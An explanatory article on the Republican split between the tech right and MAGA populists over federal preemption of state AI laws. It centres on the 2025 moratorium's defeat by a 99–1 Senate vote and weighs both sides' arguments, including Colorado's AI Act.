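# The tech right and MAGA populists on federal preemption of state AI laws

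## The 2025 moratorium and the 99–1 vote against it

By 2025, Congress had passed very little legislation on artificial intelligence (AI), while the states had passed a good deal. Republicans disagreed about whether the federal government should stop states from regulating AI. The disagreement was sharpest over a proposed moratorium in President Donald Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The version that first passed the House of Representatives would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, 2025, and Trump pursued the same aim through an executive order that December.

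### Terms and camps

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject, and its form determines how much authority states lose. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (The Verge), Nguyen compares this to the minimum wage, which states may set above the federal level. A federal ceiling rules out stricter state laws. The moratorium fits neither description well because it would have suspended state rules without a federal rule to replace them.

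The moratorium had a chance of passing because it was part of budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. An ordinary bill needs 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to hold up a vote by prolonging debate. Republicans held 53 seats and the vice president breaks ties, so they could win without Democratic votes if no more than three Republicans defected.

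The tech right consists of Trump-allied technology investors, founders and officials who want light regulation of AI. They include David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar," and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They wanted one national rule instead of what they called a "patchwork" of differing state laws for the same product. Their chief ally in the Senate was Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee.

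MAGA populists are Trump supporters who distrust large technology companies and want them restrained. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, hosts their best-known programme, *War Room*. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, heads the Article III Project, an advocacy group. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, took the same side in Congress. They called the plan an "AI amnesty", meaning preemption that removes state rules without putting federal duties in their place.

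Supporters and critics of the moratorium never divided neatly into the tech right and MAGA populists. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, supported it, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), though he was also chief marketing officer of an AI startup. *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*, a news explainer, names Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, among the critics. Democrats also opposed the moratorium. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon attacked it on the Senate floor on June 3 as "a blanket, 10-year ban" (Merkley (2025), in *AI Civil Rights Act*), and the Democrats' 47 votes meant that a few Republicans could decide the outcome.

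### From a think tank to the House bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed the idea in 2024. In *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, he argued that more than 700 pending federal and state AI proposals threatened to overwhelm developers with paperwork. He wanted Congress to declare a "learning period" with no new general AI regulator, no licensing schemes and no open-ended liability for algorithms, during which federal law would preempt state rules that interfered with a national market. His precedents were the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which held off discriminatory taxes on online commerce, and a 2004 law that restrained federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. Existing civil rights and consumer law would still apply, and he expected exceptions for fields that states have traditionally run, such as insurance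 and education. His pause also covered new federal mandates, whereas the text that House Republicans wrote a year later restricted only the states.

Cruz floated the idea at a Senate hearing in May 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told him it was "very difficult to imagine" how the company would comply with fifty sets of regulation (Brown and O'Brien 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). That month the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a moratorium into the budget bill as Section 43201. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce (quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*, which favoured the measure).

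Because the moratorium banned enforcement, it covered existing state laws as well as future ones. It also applied to "automated decision systems", a broad phrase. *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, warned that the text could void state laws on algorithmic technologies well beyond what most people mean by AI. One exception protected generally applicable laws, such as a consumer-protection statute that treats AI like any other product. Before the floor vote, the drafters added another for state laws that impose criminal penalties, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* noted. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

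Greene was one of the 215 who voted for the bill (Washington Examiner, 2025). On June 3 she wrote on X that she "did not know about this section" on pages 278–279 and would have voted no if she had. Two days later, at a hearing she was chairing, she said she had thought she "was voting on taxes, energy, and border security", MeriTalk reported. Her claim can't be verified, but it is believable, since it made her look bad and Democrats mocked her for not reading the bill. Another Republican, Mike Flood of Nebraska, had just made the same admission about a different clause, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. With the other votes unchanged, a no from Greene would have defeated the bill. She now promised to vote no if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it.

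### The Senate version and the $500 million

The Senate could not adopt the House text unchanged. Its Byrd Rule bars from reconciliation any provision that does not affect the budget, or affects it only incidentally to some other purpose, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank opposed to the moratorium, explains. A flat ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money, so Cruz's committee made the ban a condition on federal funds. The text it released on June 5 added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them, and a state had to pause its AI rules to be eligible (Roll Call, *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*, 2025). The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on whether provisions comply with the rule, accepted this approach. The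 drafters also gave the moratorium a milder name, "temporary pause".

The bill contained $500 million in new money, but a state that defied the moratorium may have stood to lose more. BEAD already had $42.45 billion, committed to the states, and the June 5 text would have let the Commerce Department claw that back as well, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). After the parliamentarian asked for clearer language, Cruz's committee published a revision on June 25 and insisted that a state had to comply "if-and only if" it chose to take some of the new $500 million, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*.

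Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, disagreed. A memo from committee Democrats argued that one section froze all further BEAD payments to broadband providers until a state certified that it was observing the pause, and that another required the certification even from states that didn't want any of the new money. It gave the example of Utah, which had an AI law and a BEAD allocation of $317 million. An even split of the $500 million would give each state $10 million, so Utah stood to lose about thirty times as much on Cantwell's reading as on Cruz's. The law firm Goodwin (2025) read the revised wording as applying only to the $500 million. Cruz and Cantwell were still arguing about it on June 30, and no agency or court ever had to decide.

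### The lobbying of June

Besides Sacks and Cruz, the moratorium's supporters included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. Amazon and Google also backed it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025). Cruz's committee collected and published endorsements from associations of manufacturers and retailers.

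More than 260 state legislators, from all fifty states, signed a letter opposing the moratorium. Forty attorneys general from both parties also signed a protest letter, calling the proposal "irresponsible", StateScoop reported. (Nguyen gives the number as 37, but most accounts say 40.) Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, asked the leaders of Congress to drop it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed it as well. Its analyst Daniel Cochrane told the Associated Press that conservatives all wanted to beat China but differed over "prescriptions for doing so". Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who blames a chatbot for her son's suicide and has sued its maker, wrote to lawmakers with other bereaved parents. Many of these opponents had little in common with Bannon, and they had been campaigning for weeks before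 he focused on the issue.

### The compromise and its collapse

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been one of the moratorium's loudest Republican critics in the Senate. Her state's ELVIS Act, which is popular with the Nashville music industry, restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent, and she had long campaigned for children's safety online. On June 29, she and Cruz announced a deal that would shorten the pause from ten years to five. The exception for generally applicable laws would also name several kinds of law, including those on child safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, image or likeness. Blackburn also hoped that Cruz would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* (2025).

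The exempted laws, however, kept their protection only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That night the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis concluding that the text probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about (LawAI). The ELVIS Act, for example, restricts what AI tools may do with a voice, so it burdens those tools by design, and a company could argue in court that the burden was undue. *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, expected so much litigation that the result would be a new patchwork (Andrews). Supporters thought this alarmist. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* presents the change as a simple clarification that named a few more laws the moratorium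 would leave alone. But nobody could say how a judge would read "undue", and the states would have carried the risk.

On Monday morning the compromise seemed to have the votes. Nguyen reconstructs the day from interviews, mainly with Bannon and Davis. At eight Davis phoned Bannon, told him the deal was worse than the original, and took over the first hour of *War Room* to urge viewers to call their senators. By Davis's own count, 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon spoke to Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she walked away from the deal. Around six in the evening he announced on air that she had. Two hours later she confirmed it in a statement, saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". By nine she and Cantwell had filed an amendment to delete the entire provision.

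Bannon and Davis claimed credit, and a lobbyist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Nguyen that their account was more or less right. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had talked her out of the deal. Transformer gives more weight to the legal analysis, which advocacy groups had spent Monday presenting to Senate leaders. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* also cites pressure from child-safety advocates, Republican governors and House Republicans. These accounts are compatible, because the analysis gave Blackburn a reason to abandon the deal and the populists made it safe for her to do so. However, the evidence of the populists' influence comes mainly from Bannon and Davis themselves.

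Trump could still have rescued the plan. Cruz said the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Davis was texting Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite what Davis described as heavy pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. Lobbyists expected a presidential statement at one in the morning, but none came. Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and the Democrats made up 50 votes against the moratorium, a tie that Vice President J.D. Vance could have broken in its favour. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on to Blackburn's amendment, bringing the total to 51.

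### What the count measures

Cruz withdrew the compromise, blamed "outside interests" and urged colleagues to support the amendment to strike his provision. The Senate voted on the amendment shortly after four in the morning on July 1, and Cruz and all but one of the other Republicans supported it. The Senate then passed the larger bill 51–50, with Vance breaking the tie. The House agreed on July 3, and Trump signed the bill the next day.

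Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only no vote, but this is poor evidence that he wanted the moratorium. Reporters recorded no explanation from him. Mowshowitz wrote that Tillis was voting against all amendments on principle, but gave no source. Tillis opposed the larger bill and had just announced his retirement, which he said left him free "to call balls and strikes", though that remark was not about AI.

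It is unclear how many of the 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium actually opposed it. Nguyen takes the 52 Republican votes among them as a display of the populists' strength. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst who had defended the compromise, says that party leaders arranged the result. In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, he says that Blackburn's exit had thrown Republicans into chaos just before the final vote on the whole bill, and that the leaders wanted a 100–0 vote to reunite them and to signal that this "wasn't the real count". Chilson was on the losing side and had reason to play down the defeat, but his account fits Cruz's remark that night that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", quoted in Ars Technica's *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. It also fits the position a few hours earlier, when only four Republicans had openly joined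 the Democrats.

The evidence supports a count of at least 51 senators against the moratorium. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* reports that Rick Scott of Florida, John Cornyn of Texas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had all raised concerns in June. Some or all of them might have voted to strike in a contested count. The rest of the 99 were Republicans who saw no benefit in going on record for a moratorium that was going to fail. Senators who voted to strike did not necessarily support every kind of state AI law. Blackburn had been ready to accept a five-year pause if it exempted laws protecting children and musicians, and Transformer guessed that a moratorium limited to state laws on extreme AI risks would have passed. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, whose House committee had put the moratorium into the bill, did not take the 99–1 vote as the end of his party's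 effort. "We're still gonna work it," he said, in a remark quoted by Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington.

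## The tech right's case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption made much the same case before and after the 99–1 vote. They argue that differing state laws cost small companies most, and that AI development is interstate commerce and so a matter for Congress. They also argue that without a national rule, a few large Democratic states will set the rules for everyone and impose their politics on the models, and that delay helps China. Sacks, Andreessen, Cruz and Thierer don't stress these arguments equally. Andreessen's firm writes mostly about start-ups, while Cruz prefers to talk about China and California.

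### The cost to small companies

"You have 50 different states running in 50 different directions," Sacks said in December 2025, in an interview quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). He thought that would be hardest on small companies and start-ups. The reasoning is that a company has to read each state's law, work out whether it applies and keep the records it requires, and much of that work is the same for ten employees as for ten thousand. If that work costs $200,000 a year, a start-up with $2 million in revenue spends 10 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion spends 0.001 percent.

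In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to start-ups, which they call "Little Tech". Thierer quoted a blunter version of the argument, "paperwork favors the powerful", in his testimony to the September 2025 House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. State bills also add to the paperwork because, according to an article in Lawfare, they define "developers", "deployers" and "distributors" in conflicting ways.

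The argument is plausible, but its supporters admit they lack figures. Courts sometimes have to weigh what a state AI law costs businesses elsewhere against its benefits within the state, and Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, an essay published by Andreessen Horowitz, write that judges "almost never have the data to do this well". Crenshaw (2026) made a similar complaint about Colorado that October on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. His *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* objected that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what its new AI rules would cost, and asked for one. Missing data doesn't mean the costs are small. Privacy law offers a rough comparison, since the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* notes that businesses have long said California's Consumer Privacy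 Act burdened them heavily, though their complaints don't measure the burden.

Several large technology companies backed the moratorium, which is odd if a patchwork of state laws protects them from small rivals. Either the patchwork hurts them too, or they object more to what the state laws require than to how the laws differ.

### Bills, laws and the companies they bind

Supporters usually measure the patchwork of state AI laws by counting bills. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, pointed to more than 1,000 pending measures and warned of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". The usual count of state AI bills for 2025 is about 1,100. But most bills don't become law. Sacks cited more than 1,200 bills and over 100 enacted measures, or about one in twelve, in a post that the trading platform Webull carried in a news item.

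Even fewer bind the companies that build AI. Addicting Info's October 2026 overview, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, sorts the state laws by subject. Many deal with deceptive election ads and mostly concern campaigns. Others cover automated decisions about people and mostly bind the employers, lenders and insurers that use the software. Some narrower laws apply to developers. For example, Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued over it.

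Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have laws written mainly for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. These laws are a poor example of a burden on start-ups because they apply to the largest companies. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The laws are also similar. California and New York both require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A company can build one reporting system around the shorter deadline.

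The similarity may not last. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), and Massachusetts legislators have been negotiating their own proposal. OpenAI has nonetheless treated the states as a workable route to common rules. Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that the company's chief strategist calls this "reverse federalism", though its president helps fund a political group that wants preemption.

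Supporters can fairly answer that bills matter even when they fail, because a start-up planning next year's product has to guess which of them will pass. That uncertainty is a burden, but it would be a mistake to measure it as if every bill were a law.

### Colorado's AI Act

Supporters nearly always cite Colorado's AI Act as their example of a bad state law. Passed in May 2024, it was the first comprehensive state AI law. It covered "high-risk" systems, which help make important decisions in fields such as employment, lending, insurance and health care. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act's central duty was for developers, and the "deployers" who use their systems on people, to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. The act also called for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and detailed disclosures. A company that met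 certain conditions was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the state could try to rebut that presumption.

Supporters object most to that duty. Courts decide case by case what "reasonable care" requires, so a developer can't be sure in advance what it demands of a general-purpose model that thousands of businesses will use in ways the developer never sees. "No one's quite sure how to implement it," Sacks said, as MeriTalk reported.

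Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect, so no company ever operated under its rules, and any figure for their cost can only be a forecast or the cost of preparing for them. In August 2025 the state moved the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Governor Jared Polis then convened a group of industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates, which proposed a new framework in March 2026, and on May 14 he signed a narrower law to replace the act. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal still named the act as an example in July 2026, after its repeal.

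The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, if the attorney general finishes the rules in time. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. Instead, deployers must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision is unfavourable, deployers must explain it within 30 days, and the person may ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. Developers must document what their systems are for and where they fail. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. Existing anti-discrimination law still applies, and developers and deployers share liability according to fault.

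Both sides can cite this history. Colorado passed a law so hard to apply that it had to start again, as supporters of preemption had predicted. But the state corrected the law before any company had to comply, and Congress did not force it to. Federal pressure may have helped, since the White House had criticised the act for months. xAI's lawsuit could not have prompted the new framework, because the company sued in April, after the group had published its proposal.

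xAI brought four constitutional claims, including one under the Commerce Clause, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24 with an equal protection argument. Three days later the parties obtained a pause. The order by the magistrate judge, Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in that session. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The attorney general may not pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The rules were still in draft in late October 2026, so the court had not reached the merits, and the new law could take effect in January with nobody able to enforce it for some time.

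Colorado's new law shows what a patchwork looks like in practice, because California's rules on the same kind of software start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two in *A view from DC*. When an employer uses software to rank job applicants before a manager chooses, Colorado's law covers the software if the ranking affects the outcome. California's rules do not cover it if the manager understands the ranking, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide otherwise. Where California's rules apply, they require a longer notice in advance and, in many cases, a way to opt out, while Colorado's law requires a short notice first and most of the detail after an unfavourable decision.

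An employer in both states must therefore analyse the same software twice. This is extra work, but the employer can still obey both sets of rules, so they don't create the "contradiction" between state regimes that Sacks has described. California exempts small businesses below certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in revenue, as long as they don't handle large amounts of personal data or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing it. Colorado's law has no exemption for size and applies even to nonprofits.

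### Interstate commerce

Developers may write a model in one state, train it in another and sell it in all fifty. Sacks called this "clearly interstate commerce", which the framers of the Constitution meant to leave to the federal government. Thierer argues in the same testimony that Congress should assert its lead role, partly because AI products improve as more people use them, so barriers between states make them worse as well as more expensive.

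The Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate trade among the states, and few opponents of preemption deny that Congress could write a national AI law, but that doesn't mean states can't regulate AI until it does. Courts have read the clause as a limit on the states even where Congress hasn't legislated. That limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly stops laws that discriminate against other states' businesses or burden them out of proportion to the local benefit. States routinely regulate goods and services from elsewhere. Insurers follow different rules from state to state, and Thierer himself expected his 2024 moratorium to leave insurance to the states.

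Some opponents of preemption go further and defend the variety of state laws. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues that many legislatures working in parallel will find ideas that a single regulator would miss. He wants federal law to set only minimum standards, for dangers such as threats to national security.

The strength of the comparison with insurance depends on what a law regulates. A company can send different notices to job applicants in Denver and Los Angeles without changing its model, but it can't easily train a separate model for each state. The case for a single national rule is therefore much stronger for laws on how developers build models than for laws on how businesses use them, and the 2025 moratorium covered both.

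### Blue states and "woke AI"

Supporters also object to who would write the rules. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer accuse legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of imposing their will on the rest of the country. In other congressional testimony, Thierer describes a "Sacramento Effect," in which a company that can't afford to leave California and doesn't want to maintain a separate product for it applies California's rules everywhere. In September 2025, Cruz asked an audience whether they wanted "Karen Bass and comrade Mamdani" to set the rules for AI, according to a news story reposted on the Christian Community Forum. Bass is the mayor of Los Angeles, and Zohran Mamdani was then running for mayor of New York.

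This is hard to reconcile with the argument about fifty rulebooks. If California's rules become the national standard, companies face one demanding rulebook, and the complaint is about what it contains. Supporters could reply that several large states will each set different rules that companies end up following nationwide. That is possible, but it would mean four or five rulebooks, not fifty, and state laws on frontier AI have so far stayed fairly similar.

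Cruz's committee said in a one-page summary that no single state should "set AI rules for the entire country". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Cruz's home state of Texas, protested that the moratorium would stop Texas from enforcing its new laws against AI-generated child pornography and other abuses, Government Technology reported. In a post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media watchdog, Sacks called red states' wish to protect conservatives from biased AI "a worthy goal" but said it would have "limited effectiveness" while blue states had more market power. On this view, red states lose little by giving up their own laws, because blue states' rules would prevail anyway.

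The claim about "woke AI" starts from the legal concept of disparate impact. A rule has a disparate impact if it treats everyone alike but leaves one group worse off, as when a lender's neutral formula turns down more applicants of one race. Sacks told Fox Business, in *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*, that Colorado had outlawed disparate impact by AI, and that developers could be liable as well as the businesses making the decisions. A developer who feared this liability would adjust the model until results were even across groups. Sacks regards that as building a political doctrine into the model. The Justice Department used the same reasoning in its equal protection claim against the 2024 act, and also objected that the act exempted some discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

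The incentive is real, at least for systems that make decisions about people, but it is much less clear how far it would affect a chatbot's answers. Sacks's favourite example doesn't support his case. He blamed "ideological meddling" of this kind for the "black George Washington", an image from Google's Gemini, which had depicted historical figures as ethnically diverse. Those images appeared in February 2024, three months before Colorado passed its act, and no state had told Google to make that choice.

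Some conservatives doubt that ideology explains the White House's choice of targets. An essay in Compact, a magazine sympathetic to populism, calls that explanation "a canard" because the first major target of Trump's executive order was not Colorado, California or any other blue state.

### China

Cruz's strongest language is about China. In June 2025 he said that any Republican who voted to strip out the moratorium was voting "to surrender the race for AI to China" (quoted in The Daily BS, 2025). That September he gave a fuller reason in remarks published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *'We Must Do Both'*, saying that AI will change how everyone lives and will carry the values of whichever country wins.

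Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues in an essay that state laws could help China win the AI race because developers spend money and staff time on compliance, their products improve more slowly, and users turn to foreign ones. The essay cites the Chinese model DeepSeek as proof that this is already happening. But DeepSeek's breakthrough came in January 2025, before Colorado's act had taken effect and before California had passed its frontier law. The breakthrough is good evidence that Chinese competitors are strong, but not that state laws are the reason.

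Developers could provide better evidence by showing that they had delayed a release, or withheld a product from one state, because of that state's law, or by publishing the staff hours they spend on state compliance. Researchers could also compare the pace of releases before and after a law took effect. California's frontier law, in force since January 2026, now makes that possible, though much else has changed in the same period.

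Companies that sue over state AI laws have a strong reason to show harm, but xAI has so far failed to do so. Law360's case page for *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge declined to block a California law that makes developers disclose their training data, because xAI hadn't shown that the law put trade secrets at risk. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that in September another judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on nude-image tools, mainly because xAI had delayed suing, but also because he found no irreparable harm. Neither case addressed whether state law slows research, so they are only weak evidence against the China argument.

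Chinese companies that sell in a state are also subject to its laws. Colorado's new law, for example, applies to any developer doing business there. State laws therefore put American companies at a disadvantage only if states can't enforce them against foreign companies, which may well be true for models that anyone can download, or if the laws govern research done in the United States.

### Why pause before a federal law exists

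None of the four arguments is explicitly a case for stopping states before Congress has written its own rule, so supporters add a point about timing. Companies start paying for compliance as soon as a state law takes effect, and once they have built their systems around it, they can't recover the money if a federal law later replaces it. State legislatures also move faster than Congress. A pause would keep the rules from changing while Congress works, and Bradley (2025), writing for the Chamber of Commerce the day before the Senate vote, defended it as time to develop "comprehensive national regulatory frameworks".

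Supporters also describe the pause as limited. Thierer noted that states could still pass laws that don't single out AI. The American Innovators Network, a start-up lobby allied with a16z, added in *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* that many of the affected laws had not yet taken effect, so the pause would only freeze their rollout.

Thierer's favourite precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, is weaker than he makes it sound. R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'* recounts that the Act's ban on new state taxes ran for three years. The House moratorium would have lasted ten years and suspended laws already in force. A state can make up lost tax revenue in other ways, but suspending a safety law leaves people without its protection, for the whole decade if Congress then fails to act.

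### Financial interests and Sacks's new post

Critics point out that the people making this case stand to gain from it. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, and state rules could lower the value of its holdings. Sacks, also an investor, served in the White House as a special government employee, a temporary status that allows outside work. The Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, accuses him of orchestrating giveaways to the AI and crypto industries.

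Andreessen and Horowitz are open about their interest. They say their firm's political work is entirely about defending start-ups, and argue that what is good for start-ups is good for the country because American technological supremacy depends on them. This interest doesn't make the fixed-cost argument wrong, but it is a reason to want independent figures, which the debate lacks.

Sacks left the post of AI and crypto czar on March 26, 2026. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he had used up the 130 days of service his status allowed. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Michael Kratsios. The council can only advise, but Reuters reported that it would let him make recommendations on technology beyond AI. Trump had chosen him to lead it in December 2024 (McKenzie, 2024, *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI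 and Crypto 'Czar'*). The council's members include Andreessen, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

Sacks has softened his description of preemption more than his view of regulation. In his "one rulebook" post of December 2025, he denied that he wanted an "AI amnesty" or a moratorium, and promised that preemption would spare state laws on child safety and would not force communities to accept data centers. In September 2026, CBS News still called him a top Trump adviser on AI in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He told the network that it was up to developers to make their technology safe, and said of the fear that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic."

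## The populist case against an "AI amnesty"

Mike Davis told *War Room* viewers in June 2025 that the moratorium was an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", the Associated Press reported. Populists argue that AI already hurts people and that Congress has done little about it while the states have passed laws. In their view, suspending those laws without replacing them would make companies less accountable for harm.

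### Children, artists and workers

Blackburn said the federal government had failed to pass laws that keep children safe and secure copyright, but that the states had passed them.

Her example for artists was Tennessee's ELVIS Act. For children, *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* cites a Utah law that stops mental health chatbots from soliciting users with advertisements, and laws in several states that make "AI companions" disclose that they aren't human. It was published by the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns for pro-family policy and opposed the moratorium. The examples are well chosen. A company can meet a disclosure rule with a line of text, so such laws poorly illustrate the burden Sacks describes, but the moratorium covered them too.

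Bannon talks more about jobs. *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes him calling a person's twenties "the most important decade for getting into a profession" and reports his claim that AI is blocking young people from administrative, managerial and junior technical work. He blames this for Trump's falling approval among Gen Z, but that is a guess, since approval can fall for many reasons. DeSantis, Sanders of Arkansas and Hawley have also warned that the party could lose its populist appeal because of AI's rapid growth, according to the Daily Herald.

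The argument about workers supports state laws less strongly than the argument about children does. Apart from protections for artists, the laws that populists usually cite don't stop an employer from replacing staff with software. Defending these laws does leave room for states to do more later. Greene made use of this point when she wrote that nobody can foresee AI's abilities a decade from now, and that it could therefore be dangerous to tie the states' hands. Her argument is strongest as an objection to the length of the House moratorium, which would have lasted into 2035.

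### States' rights and distrust of the companies

After the Senate vote, Greene wrote in a post quoted by The Markup, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now." DeSantis objected both to preemption and to the way House leaders considered passing it that November. He called attaching it to the annual defence bill "an insult to voters" (Nusca, 2025, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*). Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, said many industries already cope with different state and local rules.

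Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws, so the states' rights argument is about whether it should. Angela Paxton, the Texas state senator, proposed that federal law cover national security and interstate commerce while states protect their own residents. This is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because a chatbot built in California and used by a child in Texas involves both interstate commerce and the safety of a state's residents.

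Many populists also believe that social media companies stifled conservative speech during the pandemic and around elections, and they see no reason to do the technology industry a favour now. That belief explains why they distrust voluntary promises, but it is little help in judging a particular AI law. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't running social networks during the pandemic. Sacks shares the grievance but concludes instead that Washington must stop blue states from building their politics into AI.

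Hawley told Mitchell that his answer to the argument about China is to keep the country from using American technology. He has introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China and American investment in Chinese AI. Bannon accuses the "Broligarchs", his word for technology billionaires, of wanting to sell China everything it needs. The charge of hypocrisy works well against an administration that allowed sales of Nvidia's chips to China while warning that state laws would help China win, but it doesn't apply to a start-up that sells no chips.

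### What the populists would accept instead

Blackburn has never opposed preemption as such, but she wants federal protections in place before Congress overrides state laws. Politico's *Poll* (2026) quotes her saying on the Senate floor in 2025 that "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" it couldn't block the states from protecting people. Her own bill, which she says Trump asked her to introduce, would create one federal rulebook with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities".

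A strict federal ceiling would not satisfy someone who believes states should govern themselves, because it would take as much authority from states as a lax one. DeSantis's position is closer to this view, although his own attempt at an AI "bill of rights" for Florida failed.

Bannon's circle fears the technology itself. Joe Allen, who wrote a book against transhumanism, told Mitchell that states can "throw sand in the gears" and should "impede these companies' advancement" as much as possible. The tech right has long suspected its opponents of wanting this. Allen would see proof that fifty sets of rules slow developers down as a reason to keep them all, whereas Blackburn would have a reason to finish a federal bill.

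### How well "amnesty" fits

An amnesty normally forgives past offences, but the moratorium would also have covered violations committed after it took effect.

In another respect, the moratorium was narrower than "amnesty" suggests, because general consumer-protection and anti-discrimination laws would have survived. A company whose chatbot defrauded customers could still have faced a fraud case, and a bereaved parent could probably still have sued under ordinary negligence law. The Institute for Family Studies warned that the moratorium would eliminate bans on AI-generated pornographic deepfakes, including child pornography, but the House text would have preserved any of those bans that carried criminal penalties.

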